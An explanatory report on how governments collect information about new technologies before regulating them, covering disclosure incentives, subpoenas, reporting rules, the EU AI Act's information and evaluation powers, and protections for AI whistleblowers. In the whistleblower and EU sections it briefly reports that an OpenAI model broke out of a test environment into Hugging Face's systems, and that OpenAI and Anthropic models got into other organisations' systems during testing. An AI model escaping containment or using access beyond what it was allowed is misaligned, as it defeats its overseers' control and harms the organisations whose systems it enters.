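# How Governments Gather Information About a New Technology Before Regulating It

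## What must a government know before it regulates a new technology?

Before regulating a new technology, a government must learn how it works, whom it harms, and what it would cost to make it safer. Public laboratories and universities can learn some of this through ordinary research. The rest is information about private businesses and their products, which officials get by asking companies, compelling them to answer, or testing the products themselves. An agency can have the legal power to obtain information from companies or people, known as information-gathering authority, without the power to tell them how to behave, and vice versa.

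Part of the difficulty is timing. A rule written too early may forbid the wrong thing or lock in a safeguard that does not work, while one written too late comes after the harm, when factories, jobs and customers already depend on the product. The problem is usually stated as the British historian of science David Collingridge put it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The essay *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, which quotes the passage, argues that this is not a true dilemma.

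Regulators have done better than Collingridge's argument suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that regulators coped well with many new technologies when these caused harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, so chemists can predict its emissions. Regulators struggled with harms whose mechanism nobody had suspected, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, which scientists discovered in the 1970s when the chemicals were already in wide use. They also struggled with loosely defined fields that cover many different activities, among which Parson included nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. On this account, a technology's novelty matters less than whether officials understand how it causes harm, which a government can set out to learn.

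*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the timing problem in AI an "evidence dilemma" and describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease it. The law covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can check the claims, and lawmakers can use the results when they write the next law.

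### Four things a regulator needs to know

In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) describe what an agency has to find out, which amounts to four kinds of knowledge. The most basic is the size of the problem, meaning how bad the harm can be and how likely it is.

The government next needs to know what is causing the harm. A cluster of car accidents may come from bad driving, bad roads or bad cars, and each would call for a different rule. When Firestone tyres began to blow out, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, had to work out how far the failures were due to heat, underinflation, the tyres' design or manufacture, and the vehicles they were fitted to.

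An agency must also know what could be done about the problem. This is true even when a rule sets a target and lets industry choose the method, because somebody has to check that the target can be met.

Finally, a government must know what each option would cost and what harm it could do. Officials considering whether to require air bags need to know the drawbacks as well as how many lives the bags would save. Air bags raise the price of new cars, which may keep people in older, less safe ones, and a bag that inflates at high speed can injure a child or a small adult.

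How much an agency needs to know depends on the rule it is considering. An agency that caps an industry's total emissions can leave the choice of equipment to the plants, but one that orders every plant to install a particular device has to know a good deal about that device.

### Why companies usually know first

Government scientists can learn as much as anyone about an epidemic or an earthquake, but a manufacturer knows more than they do about its own product. It tests the product, hears complaints from customers and workers, and knows what went into it. This gap between what the company and the regulator know is called an information asymmetry. Coglianese and colleagues think the gap is widest for remedies and their consequences. An outsider can measure the fumes leaving a factory, but the firm's engineers know how the process could run differently and how long a refit would take.

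Makers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, had evidence of its dangers years before US regulators did. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, traces this history through company papers. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote privately to the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich that the accepted workplace limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. In 1972 US and European producers, who had signed a secrecy agreement, learned that an Italian laboratory had found cancers in animals breathing 250 ppm. Disclosure threatened their markets and would have invited stricter rules, and they kept quiet. US officials heard about cancers among workers only in January 1974, when Goodrich reported three deaths from a very rare liver cancer at its Kentucky plant. Later that year the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA),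 the US workplace safety regulator, set a limit of 1 ppm.

A government can try to find such things out itself, but this usually costs more and takes longer. David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to prove that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, so he had an agency laboratory test tobacco, paper and filters. The staff repeated the work hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got nothing they could use. Kessler soon found much better evidence inside the industry.

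Better access does not make a company's account accurate, though. The PVC industry forecast that the 1 ppm limit would cost up to $90 billion and two million jobs, but an analysis in 2000 put the actual compliance cost at $278 million. Firms have the best data on costs but also a strong reason to exaggerate them. A company may also prefer not to find out about a hazard, since the knowledge could bring pressure for expensive changes. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, therefore proposes letting agencies order technology firms to carry out studies they have not done. For example, an agency that suspected an app's design was manipulating users could make the company run controlled comparisons of different designs.

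### Five ways of finding out

Governments have five main methods for gathering information they lack. These methods differ in who supplies the information, whether supplying it is voluntary, and whether it comes once or continually.

An agency sends **legal demands** to parties it chooses. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand to one named party for documents or testimony. A study order is a compulsory set of questions that an agency sends to selected companies to learn about an industry, not to prosecute them. A company must answer either one, and normally does so once. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, the news site Axios reported (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). These demands work best when the agency already knows what to ask for, because companies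 rarely hand over more than it requests.

A **reporting requirement** obliges every company in a class to send specified information to a government body, either at set intervals or whenever a named event occurs. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such requirements for frontier AI developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Officials have to choose the questions before they know what the answers will look like, and they have to decide which companies to include. For AI, they often base that decision on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advises governments to keep a way of changing both the number and the metric.

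A **registry** is a list, kept by or for a government, of who holds, makes or runs something. The owner or maker usually supplies the entry, generally because the law requires it, and updates it when something changes. Officials can use a registry to learn how many of a thing exist and whom to contact, but seldom whether any are dangerous. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) want AI developers to register systems that cost more, or use more compute, than a set amount, and they foresee nothing worse than some unnecessary paperwork. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, they listed only China, the European Union and South Korea as already having model registration.

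An **incident report** is an account of a harm or malfunction sent to a government or a public database. This mechanism draws on a wider range of sources than any other. Companies may be required to report, and users, workers and doctors may choose to. Reports arrive continuously but irregularly, because each depends on something going wrong and someone noticing. Some schemes also accept reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Bommasani and colleagues recommend an incident reporting system for AI, arguing that even a well-designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

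With **government testing**, officials or researchers they pay produce the information themselves. This work ranges from general research to the testing of AI models by government evaluation institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. The company supplies the product, and its consent matters more in some industries than in others. Anyone can buy a packet of cigarettes, but only the developer can give access to an AI model before its release. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to finishing a framework for evaluating advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, called the framework voluntary but listed whether it truly was among the open questions. Each test result applies to one version of a product, so officials have to test again when the product changes. Cohen and colleagues also point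 out that an agency limited to black-box testing, in which it can only send a system inputs and observe the outputs, may establish that the system discriminates without learning how.

### Process rules and substantive rules

A government may have to regulate a technology in order to learn about it, since a compulsory registry or reporting requirement is already a rule. It is therefore useful to distinguish process rules, which govern how developers must work and what they must document, from substantive rules, which govern what they may make or do. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule and usually a much lighter burden.

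Some argue that officials' poor understanding of a technology can be a fair reason to delay substantive rules, but not process rules, which are partly meant to improve that understanding. This distinction is central to much of the debate about AI regulation. Others would wait for firmer evidence before committing to much, and critics of process rules worry that governments will use the information they collect to justify stricter rules later.

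The line between process rules and substantive rules can blur. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule if the developer may release the model whatever the result. It becomes substantive once the government can block the release because of the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would take this step. Each would set up government evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any such model could be released.

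### When information becomes usable knowledge

Gathering information is a separate task from using it. In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, Stephenson observes that legal scholars have focused mostly on how officials use what they know. They have tended to neglect why officials would do the work of finding out more when the benefit goes largely to the public. Stephenson adds that the two aims can conflict, because the arrangement that makes the best use of existing information may give officials little reason to look for more.

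A government has usable knowledge when information is new to it, is reliable enough to act on, reaches the people deciding in time, and is reflected in a decision. That decision may be to loosen a rule or write none, if officials learn that a danger is smaller than they feared. In the 1970s, as Parson recounts, biologists suspended some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the risks. The assessment gave the biologists enough confidence to go ahead under tighter laboratory precautions.

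An agency can collect ten thousand filings and still not meet this standard. The filings may repeat what the agency already knew, contain figures that nobody has checked, or never reach the office that is writing the rule. Even prompt and accurate reports fall short if nobody uses them to make a decision.

Several of these failures occurred in the vinyl chloride case. In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US research agency for workplace hazards, issued a compulsory request for all information on the dangers of the gas. When industry representatives met the agency that July, they mentioned tumours in rats at 30,000 ppm but left out the Italian findings at 250 ppm, which were the ones relevant to the limit for workers. Cesare Maltoni, who led the Italian research, had already presented those findings at a conference in Bologna in April, but regulators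 do not seem to have noticed.

Goodrich's report of the deaths passed all four tests. OSHA held a hearing within four weeks and cut the limit to 50 ppm in early April 1974, and later to 1 ppm. But workers at the plant had been dying of the cancer since 1968. Information counts as "in time" here if it arrives before the decision, even if that is too late to prevent the harm.

The four tests also leave out a benefit that improves safety without adding to what the government knows. A company that must record its hazards where a court may later read them has a reason to reduce them, even if no official ever reads the record. Casper and colleagues count this among the chief advantages of compulsory documentation. Decisions not to regulate raise a different problem, because they often leave few records. Historians can trace a new exposure limit to the report that prompted it far more easily than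 they can explain why an agency left an industry alone, so any tally of usable knowledge will probably undercount the cases in which officials learned that they could safely do nothing.

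## Why do companies keep what they know from regulators, and when do they share it?

The vinyl chloride makers agreed in writing to keep quiet, but most industries don't need a written agreement. Coglianese and colleagues explain why by treating a regulator's search for information as a game against the firms it may regulate. When one firm tells a regulator about a hazard, or about a cheap way to reduce it, the regulator can use that information to write a rule for the whole industry, and the firm cannot take the information back. The firms are therefore better off if they all keep quiet, which is easy because it usually means doing nothing.

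A single firm may still gain by telling regulators what it knows, even when the industry as a whole benefits from silence. Economists call this sort of conflict between a group's interest and its members' interests a collective action problem. Usually the difficulty is getting people to contribute to something they all benefit from, such as a museum, but here it is getting firms to stay silent.

### A game with two firms

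In this example, two firms, A and B, make the same product and know the same damaging fact about it. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the firm. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 3, 4 |
| **A talks** | 4, 3 | 5, 5 |

If both firms stay silent, the regulator writes no rule and each firm gets 10. If only one talks, the regulator writes a strict rule and both lose, but the firm that talked loses slightly less because it has gained some goodwill and a say in the details. If both talk, the regulator can write a more sensible rule, and each gets 5.

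A firm that expects its rival to stay silent has no reason to talk, since talking would cut its payoff from 10 to 4. Both firms reason this way, so they stay silent without any agreement, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If A becomes convinced that B is about to talk, A should talk too and get 5 instead of 3. With these numbers, a firm that maximizes its average payoff should stay silent unless it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to talk.

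Now suppose A has found a cheap way to make the product safe. Regulation would cost A little and B a great deal, so A could win some of B's customers. A now gets 12 if only A talks and 11 if both talk, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 3, 4 |
| **A talks** | 12, 3 | 11, 5 |

Firm A does better by talking whatever firm B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B is silent, and 11 instead of 3 if B talks. B expects A to talk, so it chooses between staying silent for 3 and talking for 5. Both firms talk, and B gets half of what it would get if both stayed silent.

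The rest of the industry can try to prevent this by punishing firms that talk. In the second table, a punishment that lowers A's payoff by more than 2 would make silence its better choice again, if it expects B to stay silent. Coglianese and colleagues describe punishments ranging from angry phone calls to expulsion from the trade association. A former vice-president of a large retail company told them that after the firm cooperated with regulators, its competitors sometimes tried to delay its building projects.

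A regulator can also change the payoffs. Suppose that in the first table, the agency offers a reward worth 7 to a firm that talks when its rival does not. Talking alone now brings 11, more than the 10 each firm gets if both stay silent, so each firm talks whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 5, and because both talked, the agency never has to pay the reward. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which prosecutors use when they offer a deal to one member of a conspiracy.

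The model simplifies by assuming that firms either disclose everything truthfully or disclose nothing. A real company can disclose only the facts that suit it. Coglianese and colleagues accept this, but they think the regulator's basic difficulty in both cases is getting firms to give accurate information when the truth would hurt them.

### Finding a firm that will talk

A regulator's easiest course is to look for a firm that regulation would hurt less than its competitors. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, until S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would remove them from all its products. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small share of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. Its announcement showed the government that a ban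 was feasible. Similarly, the US road-safety agency could not develop a meaningful standard for rating tyres until one manufacturer, Uniroyal, submitted its own proposal.

Such a firm gains most from a rule that fits the technology it already owns, and an agency that listens only to that firm may end up writing that rule. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise officials to compare accounts from several sources. They would give more weight to one firm's forecast of modest costs, even if most similar firms forecast ruinous ones, because high estimates serve the industry's interest. But by their reasoning, a low estimate can also be self-serving if the firm making it wants a rule that burdens its rivals.

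A firm that gives regulators information its competitors withhold also needs protection from the rest of its industry. Agencies can promise confidentiality, and they can hide who gave them a tip by waiting to use it until another source confirms it. In 1992 a US appeals court strengthened such promises by ruling that the government could withhold from the public almost any business information that companies had volunteered.

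Informal contact also protects firms, because rivals are less likely to find out about it. It is quick and allows follow-up questions. A US official working on a rule for motorcycle brakes phoned the trade association to ask how temperature affects the friction between brake linings and discs. Agencies can reward helpful firms informally too, for example by returning their calls and telling them what to expect.

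Coglianese and colleagues cite William West's study of sixteen proposed rules that US agencies changed before making them final. New evidence from public comments substantially influenced only one rule, while informal political processes led to changes in fourteen. This suggests that much of the bargaining happens off the record, but it doesn't show that officials got accurate information that way.

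When every firm benefits from withholding information, regulators have to offer something in return for it. Simply asking firms to volunteer information tends to disappoint, as governments later found with nanomaterials. The US Environmental Protection Agency did better when it waived penalties for five years for companies that handed over overdue studies of toxic substances. It received 11,000 studies, though some companies blamed unclear rules for the delay. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has exempted workplaces with strong safety records from regular inspections if they let officials review their safety practices in detail. What officials learn from these reviews helps them spot problems elsewhere. By 2004, more than 1,000 workplaces had joined.

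Firms also become more willing to share once withholding information can no longer prevent a rule. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required a 50% cut in the use of chlorofluorocarbons and set up a panel to work out how to achieve it. Companies that had to meet the target used the panel to pool their expertise. The substitutes and new processes they found cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%.

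### Should regulators deal in private?

Coglianese and colleagues conclude that some secrecy helps regulators learn. US law favours openness. Federal advisory committees, for instance, must meet in public and include competing interests, so a firm that shared an industry secret with one would also reveal it to its rivals. Coglianese and colleagues argue that openness helps to prevent rules biased towards industry but can make rules written in ignorance more likely, and that lawmakers have worried about the first problem and neglected the second.

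Private dealing between companies and regulators can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An agency that depends on a few companies for its facts may come to see the problem as they do. In 1977 a US appeals court considered complaints that staff of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, had met broadcasters and other interest groups dozens of times after the public comment period on a cable television rule had closed. The court condemned the secrecy as unfair. Later courts abandoned much of that ruling, but many agencies still make staff record their outside contacts after the agency has proposed a rule. Much of the private discussion now takes place before the proposal.

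Coglianese and colleagues argue that companies will volunteer favourable information whether the process is open or closed, so privacy mainly helps to bring out unfavourable information. This is only partly convincing, because rivals, academics and campaigners can challenge a claim made in public but not one made over the telephone. Coglianese and colleagues also admit that the rewards they recommend are hard to tell apart from favours. They support their case with examples and interviews, but do not measure whether agencies that worked in private learned more than similar agencies that worked in the open.

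They do propose safeguards. Agencies could keep their contacts confidential for three to five years, with auditors watching for corruption, and then publish the records. Officials would also have to confirm privately learned information through more open means before basing a rule on it, because US courts expect an agency to justify its rules from a public record. This last safeguard is probably the strongest, but it does not cover private conversations that persuade an agency not to write a rule.

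### Who supplies evidence when the process is open?

A US agency that proposes a rule must usually publish it, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied who brings evidence to this process when the subject is AI. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, leaving out very short submissions and mass mailings. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

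Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group but cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may be dividing the work. They add that citing so few sources conflicts with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy.

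Some scholars fear that companies can capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, but Tran and colleagues find little support for this in public comments alone. However, just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own publications.

The study cannot show what companies held back, because it counts citations and a company describing tests of its own model may have nothing to cite. It also leaves out reports attached to comments, which might include data from such tests. Still, the study's findings fit the logic of the game, in which an open process attracts published knowledge from people who lose nothing by sharing it but gives companies little reason to reveal facts that count against them.

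The study also doesn't measure what agencies did with the evidence. It cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Protecting insiders at AI companies

Employees know much of what their company knows, and their interests can differ from the company's. In 2003 an insider tipped off New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, about illegal trading in mutual funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, then investigated and wrote new rules for the industry. Regulators can also seek out insiders, as the FDA did among current and former tobacco employees.

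Employees have more to fear from retribution than companies do, because they can lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones in the same industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore forbids nuclear plants and their contractors to punish staff who report violations to it. It also forbids them to settle employment disputes on terms that would stop staff from talking to the agency.

AI employees have much patchier protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes US law as of August 2026. A federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it does not cover private companies. Other federal laws generally protect private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of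 lawbreaking. California's SB 53 protects AI staff who warn of dangers that may be legal, but according to the paper the danger must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

These limits matter because much of what worries AI staff is not illegal. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk and warned the government beforehand. They favour a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors.

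Employees can also face heavy financial pressure to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

A law against retaliation also helps only if an employee can show why the company acted, which is often in dispute. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

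*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of the three researchers had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The article is an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, and it takes the researchers' side. If their account is right, OpenAI fired people partly for talking to the kind of outside evaluator it had just promised the White House it would work with. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

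Some insiders have gone to lawmakers. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He had published a statement on X the month before. All these warnings went to the public, outside evaluators or lawmakers. It is harder to tell what AI staff have told regulators, because an employee who reported in confidence would have good reason to leave no public trace.

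## What can subpoenas and other legal demands uncover?

When firms and employees won't volunteer the information a regulator needs, the regulator may have the legal power to demand it. In 1950 the US Supreme Court described this as a power to get information from those "who are most interested in not doing so" (quoted by Coglianese and colleagues). Congress grants the power agency by agency, and some agencies lack it. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications policy office, quotes the researcher Alex Engler's view that many agencies can neither subpoena data, code and models nor audit them competently.

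### Agency subpoenas

An agency can issue a subpoena only if Congress has authorised it to demand documents or testimony for that kind of inquiry. An official signs the subpoena, which names the party, describes the records and sets a deadline. The company's lawyers usually negotiate over which years the subpoena covers and whose email the company must search, and they may ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses, the agency generally cannot punish it directly and has to ask a federal court for an order. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court.

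The court then applies a test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to stop acting together on prices, and later demanded detailed reports to check whether they had obeyed. The companies refused. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC and held that a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information sought is reasonably relevant.

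An agency does not need evidence that anyone has broken the law before it demands information. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or simply to assure itself that the law is being followed. A regulator facing a new technology can therefore ask questions before anyone has shown harm. But this standard does not give the agency authority that Congress withheld, and a court will still protect privileged legal advice and can refuse to enforce an unreasonably burdensome demand.

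### The FTC's study orders

The FTC demanded the reports in *Morton Salt* under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and management. The agency now uses section 6(b) mainly to study industries.

FTC staff choose the companies and draft the questions, and the commissioners vote on whether to send them. The companies typically have 45 days to answer, though they often negotiate extensions. Staff then compare the answers and write a report, which must leave out trade secrets. A company that ignores an order faces a daily fine starting 30 days after the FTC notifies it that it is in default.

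A subpoena for documents can obtain only records that already exist, while an FTC study order can require a company to compile figures and explain its practices. Companies answer these orders cautiously because the FTC can use what it learns to decide whom to investigate.

Gathering information through legal demands is slow. In December 2020 the FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies about how they used personal data, and it published the results in September 2024.

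### Congressional subpoenas

Congress itself can also demand information. The House and Senate delegate this power to their committees, and many committee chairs can issue a subpoena without a vote. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court accepted that lawmakers need this power to legislate well. The inquiry must concern a subject on which Congress could pass a law.

Companies can rarely get a court to block a congressional subpoena in advance, because the Constitution protects lawmakers from lawsuits over their legislative work. If a company refuses to comply, the full chamber can vote to hold it in contempt. Congress can then refer the case for prosecution or ask a court to order compliance.

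Committees have more freedom than agencies to publish what they get. In 1998 a House committee under Thomas Bliley subpoenaed about 39,000 tobacco industry documents that the companies had withheld as confidential communications with their lawyers. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the committee put the documents online in April. Two months later the Senate dropped the main tobacco bill, so the disclosure did not produce a law that year.

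A committee's interest also depends on which party controls it, and House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, every two years.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, two ways to get information about general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office does most of this information gathering.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a model's provider for the documents that the Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to the official text on the Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider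 remains responsible for what they send.

These requests must relate to compliance with the Act or to the work of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Commission. The FTC's study orders have a broader purpose, since the FTC can study an industry simply to understand it.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this when the answers to its requests are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A warning from the Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation. Before testing, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

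The Commission can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and any level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These rules largely avoid the problem with black-box testing that Cohen and colleagues described.

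The AI Office has been able to use both powers since 2 August 2026. Before then, it could only ask, and companies could delay. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

The Commission used Article 91 almost at once. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, disputed that description. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia.

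Most of those companies were probably answering questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 firms how they follow EU copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models safety questions, which covered how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

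A company that does not answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it does not answer that one either. The Act's maximum fine for model providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By October the requests covered a harder case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had got into other organisations' systems during testing that summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing out of its reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's narrow purpose could become a serious handicap, because it would have no compliance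 question on which to base a demand about the tests.

None of these accounts describes a compelled evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office may not be in a hurry to carry one out, since it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It also has few people for the job. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

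### Why a legal demand may not get a useful answer

An agency has to describe the information it wants before seeing it. If the description is too broad, the company can object that the demand is indefinite, and if it is too specific, it may miss a hazard officials have never heard of. Even a broad request may not uncover everything relevant. In 1973, the vinyl chloride makers left the Italian findings out of their response to one.

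Even a precise question may get an incomplete answer. In the FTC's social media study, no company gave a comprehensive list of the outside parties with whom it shared users' data. An agency can ask again, but each round of questions takes time. The answers also describe the company only as it was when it wrote them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that such intermittent oversight is poorly suited to AI agents, because they act on their own between checks.

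Lawsuits can delay the government's access to information by years. In the 1970s the FTC ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report their sales, costs and profits separately for each line of business. Many sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978, about four years after the dispute began.

A US company can seldom refuse to answer an agency because the information is a trade secret, but secrecy limits what the agency can do with the answer. Officials may be unable to publish the key fact or share it with another regulator, and they may struggle to justify a rule when the public cannot see the main evidence for it. The EU has a similar difficulty when it wants to fine a company using documents obtained from someone else. Under the July 2026 rules, the accused company gets redacted copies, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the originals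 provided they keep them confidential.

#### Free speech

US companies can also object that a demand violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of requirements that a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products, but less tolerant of requirements that the business give an opinion.

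A 2022 California law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the assessments to the state attorney general on request. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on a disputed subject. The state's promise to keep the assessments confidential did not change the court's conclusion. A month later the same court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

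Both laws imposed ongoing duties on whole classes of companies, so the rulings do not directly threaten an ordinary subpoena for existing records. They are a bigger problem for proposals like Cohen and colleagues', which would let agencies order companies to study their own products. An order to run a defined experiment and hand over the data would probably be easier to defend than an order to explain how dangerous the product is.

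#### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires US federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year. The agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then submits a revised version, takes comments for another 30 days and waits for a decision. The process commonly takes six months or more. The Act covers both voluntary and compulsory surveys, but it exempts investigations of particular companies and does not bind Congress.

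An agency can ask for emergency approval, which lasts up to 180 days. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, did so in January 2024. It wanted to know how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using to run the computers that earn them digital coins. Its own estimate ranged widely, from 0.6% to 2.3% of all US electricity consumption. The agency argued that it could not wait because a sharp rise in the price of Bitcoin was encouraging more mining while cold weather strained the power grid.

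The budget office agreed within days, and the EIA told 82 mining companies to report their electricity use each month until July. On 22 February a Texas trade group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. A federal judge halted the survey the next day, finding that the agency had probably failed to justify the emergency. By 1 March the EIA had agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with the normal 60-day comment period.

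Other agencies avoid the approval process by questioning nine companies or fewer. The FTC's social media study covered nine, and its two AI studies covered five and seven. When it wanted to question about 25 firms that buy patents and demand payment from alleged infringers, it spent roughly ten months getting approval. This limit matters less for frontier AI, where a few companies build the leading models, than for chatbot apps, which many small firms make. The European Commission has no such limit and questioned more than 30 AI companies in its first month of enforcement.

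### Tobacco: learning without a subpoena

The FDA could regulate cigarettes under existing law only if it could show that the makers intended nicotine to act on the body as a drug. Its laboratory tests had failed partly because they could measure the nicotine in a cigarette but could not show why it was there. The FDA had no general subpoena power to demand internal records, so it looked for people and documents outside the companies' control.

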